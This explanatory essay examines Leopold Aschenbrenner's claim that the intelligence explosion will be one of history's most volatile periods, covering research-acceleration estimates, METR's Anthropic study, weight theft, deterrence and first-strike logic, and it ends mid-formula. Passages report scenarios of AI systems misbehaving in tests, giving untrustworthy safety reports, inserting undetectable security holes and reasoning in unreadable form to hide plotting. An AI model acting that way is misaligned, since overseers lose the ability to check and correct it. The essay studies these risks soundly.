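# Aschenbrenner's claim that the intelligence explosion will be one of history's most volatile periods

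## What Aschenbrenner claimed

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay on the future of AI, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the "intelligence explosion" and the time just after it would be "one of the most volatile, tense, dangerous, and wildest periods" in history. He used the term to mean a rapid rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond any human, driven by AI systems that do AI research. He expected it to begin before 2030.

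Aschenbrenner concludes that the intelligence explosion will be one of the most volatile periods in history. For that to be true, the period must rank with the world wars or the worst of the Cold War, but it need not surpass them all. People often credit him with the stronger claim that no period in history will have been as volatile, and some of his own wording comes close to it. A page before the sentence above, he writes of "the most extreme situation humanity has ever faced", and later he expects what will "likely be the tensest international situation ever seen". The weaker claim is the better one to test, because if it fails, the stronger one fails too.

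### The author and his stake

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on its Superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that the company had fired him for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner says the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He had also sent OpenAI's board a memo calling the company's defences against foreign spies badly inadequate. In a podcast interview quoted by NDTV, he said OpenAI had made it explicit that this memo was "a major reason" for the dismissal. According to Fortune, an OpenAI spokesperson said that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that the company disputed many of his later statements.

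Two months later he published the essay and launched a hedge fund, also named Situational Awareness. The fund invests in companies that stand to gain from AI. In 2025 its spokesperson told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had almost all of his net worth in it. By November 2026 it managed more than $10 billion, including a stake of about $5 billion in the AI developer Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. So he profits when investors come to share his view that AI will advance quickly. Some former colleagues accuse him of turning worries about safety into a sales pitch, while friends answer that he is backing his beliefs with his own money.

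Roytburg (2026) reported in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that in July 2026 the fund, which had borrowed heavily to buy AI-related shares, lost 67% in a month and sold most of its public holdings to the investment firm Citadel. Trading losses do not test a claim about what happens after AI can do AI research. Trading gains would not test it either, because shares in chipmakers and data centres can rise sharply in an ordinary investment boom that doesn't lead to an intelligence explosion.

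### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition. Aschenbrenner uses the term for AI that can do the work of a skilled remote worker, someone who does their whole job on a computer. The job that matters most to him is AI research, which he describes as reading the literature, thinking of ideas, running experiments to test them and interpreting the results. "We don't need to automate everything", he writes, "just AI research." On his account, a system could start an intelligence explosion even if it could not run a biology laboratory or fix a sink.

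Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at almost all intellectual work. Aschenbrenner compares the gap to the one between an adult and a child in elementary school.

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. He reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Aschenbrenner's version starts with less capable machines. His first automated researchers need only match expert humans, because a company could run enormous numbers of them day and night. He argues that their combined effort would produce a decade of progress in about a year.

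He measures that progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so five are a factor of 100,000. He counts "effective compute", which is the raw computing power that goes into a model multiplied by the gains from better methods that get the same performance out of less of it. Each source, by his estimate, adds about half an OOM a year. He likens OpenAI's GPT-2 model of 2019 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released in 2023, to a smart high-school student, and projects another jump of that size, about five OOMs, by the end of 2027. The two trends alone would add about four OOMs in those four years, somewhat less than he projects.

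Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. They can cost billions of dollars to produce, but a thief who copies them has the model. Alignment means making AI systems reliably act as intended, including basics such as not lying or breaking the law. Developers now do much of this by having people rate a model's answers, but Aschenbrenner expects this method to fail once the answers are too complicated for people to judge.

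### The dates, and how firmly he holds them

Aschenbrenner calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He expects some form of US government AGI effort, which he names The Project, by 2027 or 2028. He expects the intelligence explosion to be under way by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence to exist by 2030. Elsewhere in the essay he gives a faster sequence, with AGI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. The slower one allows for a year or two in which AI can do most of a researcher's job but the work left to people still slows progress.

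Aschenbrenner calls this course of events "the single most likely scenario" for the decade, but adds that he has "almost certainly" got important parts of it wrong and that the error bars are very large. These statements are consistent, because the most likely of many scenarios can still have much less than an even chance of happening. He gives no probability for this one in his closing chapter, where he calls it the most likely.

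Aschenbrenner argues that companies can scale up AI by orders of magnitude so quickly in the 2020s because spending on it started from almost nothing and chip designers are still adapting their chips to it. He expects neither source of growth to last long, since a trillion-dollar training cluster is close to the most an economy can bear and designers can specialise chips for AI only once. If the build-up does not produce AGI within five to ten years, he writes, AGI "might be a long way out". On this reasoning, a delay of a year or two would weaken his forecast only slightly, but a decade without AGI would weaken it a great deal.

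Aschenbrenner's claim about volatility is separate from his dates. He says the intelligence explosion might take a few years instead of one. Someone could think 2028 is much too early and still agree that the period will be dangerous when it comes, or accept the dates and expect governments to cope.

### What "volatile" covers

Aschenbrenner expects the period to be volatile partly because of its pace. He imagines startling new capabilities arriving every week, with "basically no human-time to make good decisions". For example, the people in charge might have to decide whether to postpone the next training run by three months because the safety measurements look ambiguous. They would not fully understand the results and, unlike in ordinary times, could not wait for a study to explain them.

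He also expects the military balance between states to become unstable. Deterrence works when each side believes that an attack would bring unbearable retaliation. He thinks superintelligence would keep producing weapons and defences that undermine this belief, such as drones that could find and disable an enemy's nuclear forces, or missile defence that stops nearly everything. A country about to fall permanently behind would then have a reason to attack its rival's computing clusters while it still could. He writes that, at least at first, the incentives for a first strike "will be tremendous".

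Finally, Aschenbrenner calls loss of control "a real possibility". By the end of the explosion, people would no longer be able to follow what the AI systems were doing and would have to trust what the systems told them. He expects armed forces to rely on the systems anyway, because they will fear rivals that do.

"Volatile" therefore covers several predictions, some of which could come true without the others. If research moved very fast but deterrence held, the result would be a hectic few years, though perhaps not one of the most dangerous periods in history. Deterrence could also fail after a much slower advance in AI than Aschenbrenner forecasts. A large part of his case depends on how far each danger would set off the others.

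Aschenbrenner writes that misaligned superintelligence is "probably not the biggest AI risk". In a footnote, he explains that he is "most worried about things just being totally crazy around superintelligence". He lists new weapons of mass destruction, destructive wars and unknown unknowns, and adds that superintelligence might let authoritarian rulers dominate "for billions of years". He returns to the danger of new weapons in a later chapter, writing that, on the historical view, AGI's greatest threat to human survival is that it will let people develop new means of mass death.

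He is optimistic that alignment can be solved, but his claim would still hold if it were, because an AI system that faithfully obeys its owner is still a weapon the owner can use. A critic who shows that alignment is easier than people feared therefore addresses one danger but not the ones Aschenbrenner ranks highest.

### The twentieth century in a few years

Aschenbrenner illustrates what he expects by asking readers to imagine the world going through the geopolitical crises and man-made perils of the twentieth century "in mere years". At that pace, armies would go from horses, rifles and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth aircraft and precision weapons a couple of years after that.

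After 1945, governments had decades to work out treaties and habits of restraint for nuclear weapons, and by Aschenbrenner's account they still needed too much luck. If the same inventions arrived within a few years, governments would have to do most of that learning during the emergency.

The comparison is weaker as a forecast. The century's disasters grew out of alliances, ideologies, economic slumps and particular rulers' decisions as well as inventions, so they did not follow from inventions at a fixed rate. It is not clear that faster research would speed up those other causes to match. Slow politics might even dampen events, if governments had barely begun to respond before the technology moved on, or it might just as easily leave governments helpless. The comparison doesn't show which, because it assumes that politics and technology accelerate together.

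A fair test against history would need a more exact measure. Danger is the chance of catastrophe multiplied by its size, judged at the time. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was one of the most dangerous periods in history even though few people died, so a death count would rank it far too low. The periods compared should also be of similar length, since a single year of AI development will look volatile beside an average year of the twentieth century, but perhaps less so beside 1914 or 1940. The result also depends on whose history is considered. Aschenbrenner mentions Cortés, who with about 500 Spaniards conquered an Aztec empire of several million people. Those years were extremely volatile for the Aztecs, but most of the world never heard about the conquest.

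Volatility is the hardest to measure, because it depends on the speed of change relative to the speed of response. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says the world would have to deal with the problems raised by such a period on a timescale "far shorter than what human institutions are designed for". A useful measure would compare how long the military or economic balance takes to shift with how long governments need to notice, decide and act. Nobody seems to have compiled a data series of this kind.

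Aschenbrenner offers a table, based on work by the economist Robin Hanson, of how long the world economy has taken to double: 230,000 years in the age of hunting, 860 under farming, 58 in the era of science and commerce that began around 1730, and 15 under modern industry. The table is good evidence that the pace of growth has jumped before, but it provides little evidence about turmoil. The industrial row alone begins in 1903 and covers both world wars as well as the long peace between the great powers that followed.

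### The chain reaction

His other comparison is with the physicists who foresaw the atomic bomb. H. G. Wells described such a weapon in a 1914 novel. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms, but he couldn't convince anyone. After experimenters discovered fission in 1938, he pressed his colleagues to keep their results secret. Enrico Fermi, Niels Bohr and most others thought it more responsible to play down the possibility of a bomb, though it was by then only about five years away.

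Aschenbrenner thinks the eventual secrecy around nuclear research changed history. In 1940 Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish a measurement suggesting that graphite would work in a reactor. Early the next year Walther Bothe, in Germany, got the same measurement wrong. With no published figure to compare against, the German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner says doomed it. He wants today's AI companies to guard their unpublished methods too.

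The story is a fair warning against dismissing a self-feeding process because it sounds crazy, but it doesn't show that AI progress will feed itself. People remember Szilard because he was right, and they tell fewer stories about the many inventors whose predicted revolutions never came. Physicists could also test by experiment whether each fission set off, on average, at least one more, which is what keeps a chain reaction going. For AI, the corresponding question is whether each round of progress makes the next easy enough to keep the acceleration going. Aschenbrenner thinks it does, based on what he calls "napkin math".

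## How automated research would compress a decade into a year

Aschenbrenner makes a rough estimate of how many automated researchers AI companies could run by 2027. He supposes that the companies will own the equivalent of tens of millions of A100s, an Nvidia chip that rented for about $1 an hour when he wrote. At 2024 prices for a version of GPT-4, $1 bought about 33,000 tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes. These chips could therefore produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. He guesses that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. Dividing a trillion by 6,000 gives nearly 170 million human equivalents, which he rounds up to 200 million. He then reserves half the chips for experiments, which leaves enough for 100 million automated researchers working day and night.

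At half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, algorithms improve by 5 OOMs in a decade. If automated researchers sped this up tenfold, they would cover those 5 OOMs in one year, a jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 but starting from AGI. At that pace, a company a few months ahead of its rivals would be ahead by several years of ordinary progress.

Aschenbrenner assumes that 100 million automated researchers would speed up research only tenfold, which he calls "conservative if anything". A leading lab had a few hundred people doing this work in 2024, and he expects the automated researchers to think many times faster than people, so he puts the increase in research effort at about a millionfold. For a tenfold speedup, each tenfold increase in effort would have to raise the pace by only about 47%. The headcount could be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred without weakening the argument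 much. The argument could fail, however, if something other than labour holds research back.

### Too few chips for experiments

AI researchers find out whether an idea works by training and running models. The automated researchers would have no more chips for this than their human predecessors had, and Aschenbrenner concedes that they might spend their time waiting for jobs to finish. He considers the limited supply of chips probably the most important bottleneck, but argues that the automated researchers could get at least ten times as much out of the same chips.

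Aschenbrenner gives several reasons. Researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. The first transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed only eight chips for a few days. He projects that a 2027 training cluster could train 100,000 GPT-4-level models in a year. Colleagues at AI labs agreed with him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments would cut the computing needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. He also expects AI systems to develop better intuition than any person about which experiments to run, because they could learn from the results of millions of them.

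These savings are plausible, but a lab can make most of them only once. After the automated researchers stop wasting chips on buggy code, they can't gain another factor of ten the same way. Aschenbrenner's other reason matters more for a sustained explosion. He writes that each tenfold increase in training efficiency would give the researchers ten times as much effective compute for their experiments, and this gain would recur with every improvement.

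The best counterargument Aschenbrenner had heard came from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why academic machine-learning researchers contribute so little to progress if extra research effort speeds it up so much. The academics numbered at least in the tens of thousands, while the teams inside the leading labs had perhaps a thousand people in total. Bradbury's explanation is that the academics don't have enough compute.

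Aschenbrenner replies that only a few thousand of the academics are comparable in quality, that until recently most of them did not study large language models, and that they lack the labs' unpublished knowledge. They also cannot copy themselves or work at a hundred times human speed. He adds that Google DeepMind was rumoured to have far more experiment compute than OpenAI, yet did not seem to be pulling far ahead on algorithms.

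His replies show that the academics are a poor stand-in for automated researchers, but not how much compute matters. The comparison with DeepMind is a better test because both labs had skilled staff and plenty of unpublished knowledge, but it depends on a rumour.

### The last tasks to automate

Suppose AI does 70% of a research project instantly, and people do the other 30% at their usual speed. The project then goes only 3.3 times as fast. For a tenfold speedup, AI would have to do at least 90% of the work, or people would have to get much faster at the remaining 30%.

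Aschenbrenner accepts this reasoning and thinks the last tenth of a researcher's job might be particularly hard to automate, which is why he allows for a slower path. By the time AI matches people at its weakest skill, he argues, it will be far better than they are at easier ones such as coding, so full automation would begin with researchers who are already superhuman in places. The slower path runs as follows:

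- In 2026/27, AI does much of an engineer's job but has blind spots elsewhere. It speeds up work by 1.5 to 2 times.
- In 2027/28, it automates more than 90% of research and makes progress at least three times as fast.
- In 2028/29, progress reaches ten times its old pace or more, and leads to superintelligence.

The first of these figures measures work, and the later ones measure progress. The two differ greatly because a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still wait as long for an experiment.

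Training the final models also takes months per run, which is a problem if the whole explosion is to last a year. Aschenbrenner suggests doing only a handful of these big runs, or giving up one of the five orders of magnitude of efficiency to finish a run in days.

### Ideas get harder to find

In most fields, researchers make the easy discoveries first and later ones take more effort, so 100 million automated researchers might be just enough to keep AI progress going at its old rate. Aschenbrenner answers this objection well. He argues that a lab might need thousands of researchers within four years to sustain the trend, but not millions. It would be an odd coincidence if automation supplied exactly the number needed to maintain the old rate.

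A harder objection is that progress might jump and then fizzle out. To test it, Aschenbrenner compares past improvement in algorithms with growth in research effort. Over four years, algorithms improved about 100-fold, or 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs), while research effort at a leading lab grew perhaps 10-fold, or 1 OOM. So each OOM of effort produced 2 OOMs of progress.

The threshold for a self-sustaining explosion is a return of 1, meaning that each order of magnitude (OOM) of research effort produces one OOM of algorithmic progress. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, the same chips can run ten times as many automated researchers, which is one OOM more effort. With a return of 2, that effort produces 2 more OOMs of progress, the next round produces 4, and so on. If the return is below 1, each round is smaller than the last. Aschenbrenner cites work by Tom Davidson and Carl Shulman,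 and by the research group Epoch AI, that also favours explosive growth.

However, the test credits all the progress to people. The labs' computing power was growing by about half an OOM a year too, so experiment compute probably rose by around 2 OOMs over the same four years. Suppose, purely for illustration, that labour and experiment compute count equally, and call the return on both together *r*. Then

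2 = *r* × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2)

and *r* is 1.33. During a rapid explosion, a company could not build data centres fast enough to keep up, so only the labour would grow. Half of 1.33 is 0.67, which is below the threshold, and the explosion fades. But if each OOM of better algorithms also makes the experiments ten times cheaper, both inputs grow together and the return is 1.33 again.

The same past data therefore support either an explosion or a fizzle, depending on how much better algorithms increase the number of experiments that a given amount of compute can run. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight, the explosion sustains itself only if each OOM of algorithmic progress is worth at least half an OOM of experiment compute. If labour has more than two-thirds of the weight, the explosion sustains itself even without this increase.

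The stretching may be less than one for one. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, so researchers can run more experiments on models of that ability. Some questions, though, concern how a method behaves in the largest models, and answering them may still take an experiment on 100,000 chips. Aschenbrenner hopes that automated researchers will learn to predict large-scale results from small ones. If they do, the stretching could be nearly one for one.

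Even with a return below 1, the year could be dramatic. Aschenbrenner points out that the jump from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of hundreds of millions could produce a big one-time gain before returns diminished. At 0.67 OOMs of progress for each OOM of effort, a millionfold increase would still yield about 4 OOMs, close to the 5 he predicts. That estimate extrapolates a long way, from a period when effort grew tenfold to one when it grows a millionfold. It also assumes that extra thinking can always substitute for missing experiments, and progress would stall sooner where it can't.

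Physics also sets some limit on efficiency gains. Aschenbrenner notes that a further 25 orders of magnitude would mean training GPT-4 with fewer than about ten arithmetic operations, which is absurd, but he sees no such obstacle to 5 orders of magnitude.

### The case against AGI by 2027

All of this assumes that AI can do a researcher's job. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the law and security site Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) argued that AI would not be able to do so by 2027. He cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that work such as AI research would be automated by 2060.

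Kannegieter's central claim was that language models match patterns in their training data but can't reason, and that they fail when a problem is new. A model trained on statements of the form "A is B" could not infer that B is A. GPT-4's accuracy at arithmetic never passed 10% once the numbers had five digits. On ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%.

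He also expected a shortage of data. Developers might run out of good public text by about 2028, and much of what experts know has never been written down. Finally, he argued that hallucinations, the confident false statements that models produce, would ruin automated research, because an AI system that built on even a few of its own fabrications would soon be useless.

Later evidence counts against the claim about reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system that only matched patterns could hardly do this.

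The objection about hallucinations has held up better, though in a weaker form. In November, OpenAI estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without human help (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). The estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

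Kannegieter was wrong to think that unreliable systems would be useless in research, because an agent that fails at half its tasks is still useful if a person can spot the failures. But millions of agents building on one another's results would have far fewer people checking them, and at these failure rates their errors would accumulate quickly.

It is not yet known when AI research will be fully automated. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, but the company aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028. That would be a little later than Aschenbrenner's date of 2027 and more than thirty years earlier than the survey's 2060.

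### Faster tasks and faster progress

*爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), a report by Tencent's technology desk on Aschenbrenner's latest letter to investors, lists several statistics he collected that show large increases in activity inside the labs. Anthropic's engineers each deliver more than 45 times as much code as in 2024. At OpenAI's research organisation, agents now work about eight days for every day worked by a human, up from 0.7 in May 2025.

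None of these numbers measures how fast AI is improving. Agents may write longer code than people would, or code for tasks nobody would have bothered with before. OpenAI warned in September that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress "likely won't keep pace" with such metrics. OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), tracks experiments and a capability index as well as agent use and lines of code.

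The best estimate of overall progress comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

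*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did over the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

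This is evidence of a real speed-up, though outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The benchmarks are also largely tasks with clear answers, and AI companies may find it easiest to improve their models on such tasks.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's estimate to infer how much AI is helping researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the study. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress must be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

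Algorithmic progress in turn depends on labour and experiment compute. Cotra gives the two equal weight, as in the illustration above, so the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in algorithms, or about 4 to 9 times. She raises this to roughly 10 times because ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up. Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times in their own labour.

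The agreement is encouraging, but people are often poor judges of their own productivity, and Cotra's figure depends on the weight given to labour. If labour counted for only a third, she would have to cube the gain instead of squaring it, and her range of 4 to 9 would become 8 to 27. By her rule, the tenfold algorithmic progress in Aschenbrenner's essay would require at least a hundredfold gain in labour, which is much more than Anthropic seems to have now but far less than a millionfold.

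One year at about double speed also can't show whether the process is self-reinforcing, because a large one-time boost from useful coding agents would look much the same at first. The test will be whether progress keeps accelerating while the supply of chips grows no faster than before.

### The forecast of November 2026

In a 167-page letter sent to his fund's investors on 24 November 2026, Aschenbrenner predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence' in 2028*).

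According to 晓静, Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms now improve two to three times as fast as they used to, and AI as a whole 1.5 to 2 times as fast. His estimate draws on METR's study, so it does not independently support that study. He forecasts that 2027 will bring as much progress as three years at the 2024 pace, with a range of two to six years.

Comparing this with the essay's tenfold speed-up takes some care because that figure covered only algorithms. The table puts both on one scale, assuming that computing power keeps adding half an OOM a year.

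| | OOMs a year from algorithms | OOMs a year in total |
|---|---|---|
| The old trend | 0.5 | 1 |
| Late 2026, according to the letter | 1 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 2 |
| 2027, the letter's median forecast | 2.5 | 3 |
| The explosion year in the 2024 essay | 5 | 5.5 |

On this reckoning, Aschenbrenner's median forecast for 2027 has algorithms improving five times as fast as they used to, which is half the speed of the explosion in the essay. The top of his range, six years of progress in one, would imply a speed slightly above the explosion's. He has therefore not backed away from his argument. The present pace fits the first step of his slower path, and the forecast for 2027 is somewhat ahead of the second.

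In the letter, he also admits how much the shortage of chips matters. He says AI researchers can write 50 times as much code but may run only about twice as many experiments. He still thinks the shortage will slow the acceleration without stopping it. These figures suggest that the amount of code is a poor measure of research speed, but they don't settle the returns test, since researchers may learn more from two well-chosen experiments than from ten careless ones.

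Aschenbrenner expects Anthropic's AI model Claude to fully automate half of the company's research and development by June 2027 and 95% of it by November. If people did the remaining work no faster than before, the maximum possible speed-up overall would rise from twofold to twentyfold in those five months. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that he assumed the curve behind these dates rather than fitting it to data, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026).

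## Why military, security and alignment pressures would peak together

Aschenbrenner expects the danger to come from how states and companies respond to faster AI research, rather than from the faster research itself. They would face pressure to turn AI into weapons before a rival does, to stop the rival from stealing it, and to keep control of systems that people no longer understand.

Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to advance weapons technology by decades within a few years. He compares the resulting gap to the one in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the US-led coalition had what he estimates was a 20-to-30-year technological lead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a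 lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

On security, he worries about the theft of algorithmic secrets and, later, of model weights. Algorithmic secrets were already worth stealing in 2024, because the labs were then working out the methods that he thought would lead to AGI. He estimates that an American lead in these methods is worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the computing power. Model weights matter later because stealing GPT-4's would have done China little good, but stealing those of an automated AI researcher would let China start its own intelligence explosion, even from far behind. He says this scenario keeps him up at night more than any other.

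Aschenbrenner expects alignment training that relies on human ratings to break down. Suppose a superhuman system writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has invented. A rater asked to look for hidden security holes "simply wouldn't know", so the training couldn't reward safe code or penalise dangerous code. In a fast explosion, this method would fail in the same months that mistakes went from embarrassing to catastrophic. The first automated researchers may reason in readable English, which would help people catch them plotting, but he expects their successors to reason in a form nobody can read.

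### How one pressure sets off another

Aschenbrenner imagines a lab partway through the intelligence explosion. Its staff have caught an AI system misbehaving in a test and adjusted their procedure until the behaviour stopped. The automated researchers say the safety measurements look good, but nobody fully trusts them or knows whether the fix will hold in a system ten or a hundred times more powerful. Then the staff learn that China has stolen the model's weights and begun its own explosion.

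The test result is the same after the theft, but pausing is now much riskier. A day earlier, a pause would have used up part of a comfortable lead, whereas now it might put the lab behind a rival that is skipping the safety work. Both governments would also rush the systems into their armed forces, each fearing that the other will do so first, and a system with a flaw that the tests missed could end up controlling weapons. The country that was losing would have a reason to attack its rival's data centres while it still could.

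In Aschenbrenner's own account, though, the three pressures would naturally peak at different times. Model weights are most worth stealing just before the explosion, alignment is hardest during it, and new weapons come afterwards because they take time to build. The pressures would coincide because governments, out of fear, would act on the weapons they expected a rival to have. The outcome therefore depends on what leaders believe about AI as well as on what it can do.

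### What a lead is worth

A lead of a given number of months is worth more when progress is faster. The table compares a two-month lead with a two-year lead, assuming the leader stops for six months to work on safety while its rival carries on.

| | Two-month lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| Value at twice normal speed | 4 months of ordinary progress | 4 years |
| Value at ten times normal speed | 20 months | 20 years |
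| Position after a six-month stop | 4 months behind | 18 months ahead |
| Value of that position at ten times normal speed | 40 months behind | 15 years ahead |

This is why Aschenbrenner treats a lead over rivals as a safety measure. A country with a two-year lead can spend six months on alignment and still be far ahead, but the same six months would erase a two-month lead.

The gap takes time to open. Suppose a rival follows the same path *L* years behind, still at normal speed, while the leader moves at ten times that speed. After *t* years of the explosion, the gap in years of ordinary progress is

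gap = *L* + 9*t*

until the rival's own explosion begins, when *t* = *L*. A two-year lead is worth only two years on the first day, 6.5 years after six months and 20 years after two years. A rival that wants to interfere should therefore do so early.

The figures hold only if the tenfold speed lasts for the whole period, whereas his central scenario has about one such year. They also measure progress in AI, not in weapons. Even if weapons advanced as fast as AI, a one-year lead would produce a ten-year gap, well short of his figure for the Gulf War. His claim that a lead of mere months could be decisive depends instead on the first superintelligences being able to disable an enemy's forces by hacking, or with a limited number of drones and new biological weapons.

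### From software to weapons

The coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 had better designs, large numbers of weapons already built, and crews trained to use them. It bombed Iraq for over five weeks before the ground war began. Its stealth aircraft came from a demonstrator that first flew in 1977, and the first ones entered service in 1983. Automated engineers might have greatly shortened the design work, but building the factories, flight-testing the aircraft and training the crews would still have taken time.

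In a paper for Forethought, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also predict uneven progress, fastest in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower where experiments are expensive. Aschenbrenner concedes that robots might cause a delay of a few years, because people would have to test them in the physical world and build the first ones before robots could build the factories, but he doubts that the delay would be longer.

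A delay of a few years in building weapons would make a large difference to his argument because it would give other governments time to see them coming. It would not shrink the leader's advantage, since a rival's factories would be slow too. Hacking is the main exception, because the software is itself the weapon. If AI could shut down an enemy's command systems, the military danger could arrive almost as fast as the research.

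### Submarines and mobile missiles

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War can't show whether a technological lead would defeat a nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner thinks such a lead probably would. He expects sabotage by drones, near-total missile defence, and better sensors that could find mobile missile launchers and even the quietest submarines.

An attacker would have to succeed almost everywhere at once. If ten missile submarines are at sea and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each, its chance of destroying all ten is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). To raise that to 99%, it would need a 99.9% chance against each. One surviving submarine could still destroy many cities unless missile defences stopped everything it fired.

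The chances would not really be independent, because a new sensor that finds one submarine may well find them all. A breakthrough would therefore be worse for the defender than this calculation implies. But the attacker would be risking its own cities on a method it had never tried in war. Submarines are also hard to find because seawater blocks radar and most light. AI can find fainter patterns in data from underwater sensors, but the attacker must still put enough sensors in the ocean, and the defender can use AI to make its submarines harder to detect.

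His conclusion that a war would be "simply no contest" therefore looks too confident, at least for the first few years. But deterrence could become much more dangerous without failing. A government that feared losing its submarines might plan to launch its missiles at the first warning of an attack, or let more officers order a launch. Either change would make an accidental war more likely, even if no disarming strike were possible.

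### What a thief could do with the weights

Aschenbrenner writes that if China stole the automated researcher, "any lead the US had would vanish". China would then have an equally good model, but it would still need chips to run copies of it and to test the copies' ideas.

Suppose China had a tenth of the leader's chips, and the leader was progressing at ten times normal speed. In Aschenbrenner's estimate of that speed-up, each tenfold increase in research effort raises the pace by about 47%. On that basis alone, China would still progress at about 6.8 times normal speed. But it would also have only a tenth of the experiment compute. If labour and experiment compute count equally, and the pace is proportional to the two combined, as in Cotra's estimate for Anthropic, China would progress at a tenth of the leader's pace, which is normal speed.

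So the theft would close the gap on the day it happened, and how quickly the gap reopened would depend largely on the supply of chips. Aschenbrenner thinks China could get the chips. In 2024 he estimated that Huawei's best AI chip was only two to three times worse than Nvidia's in performance per dollar, and he noted that China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. If he is right that China could get the chips, stolen weights would be nearly as dangerous as he says.

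### The record on leaks and on China

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote that "in the next 12-24 months, we will leak key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party. That period ended in June 2026, and the public record doesn't show whether he was right. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft can go unnoticed, and neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to announce it. His example was a Google employee who took AI code in 2022 and 2023 by pasting it into Apple's Notes app and saving the notes as PDFs. By his account, the man was caught only because he made other mistakes. The case shows how easy such a theft was, but it happened before the forecast and so can't confirm it.

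China did obtain one of the breakthroughs Aschenbrenner had in mind, though not necessarily by spying. He had expected the next advance to come from methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. OpenAI released its first model trained this way to reason at length in September 2024 and kept the details secret. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its weights and a description of the method. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which doesn't require breaking into a lab. Tighter security would do less to preserve a lab's lead if rivals can rediscover its secrets, or learn from its released models, within months.

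Aschenbrenner was right that China could compete. In 2024 he ranked its models with the second tier of American labs, and by late 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were only some months behind the leaders. But he predicted that the Chinese state would make an all-out effort once it understood what was at stake. Chinese companies still compete with one another and give away the weights of very capable models. A government convinced that such models would soon decide wars would probably not allow this for long.

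### The case for striking first

For an attack on a rival's data centres to be rational, the danger it removes must outweigh the danger it creates. Let *q* be the chance that waiting leads to permanent domination and *D* the loss if it does. Let *s* be the chance that an attack prevents this, *r* the chance that the attack starts a major war, and *W* the loss from that war. The attack is worthwhile only if

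*s* × *q* × *D* > *r* × *W*

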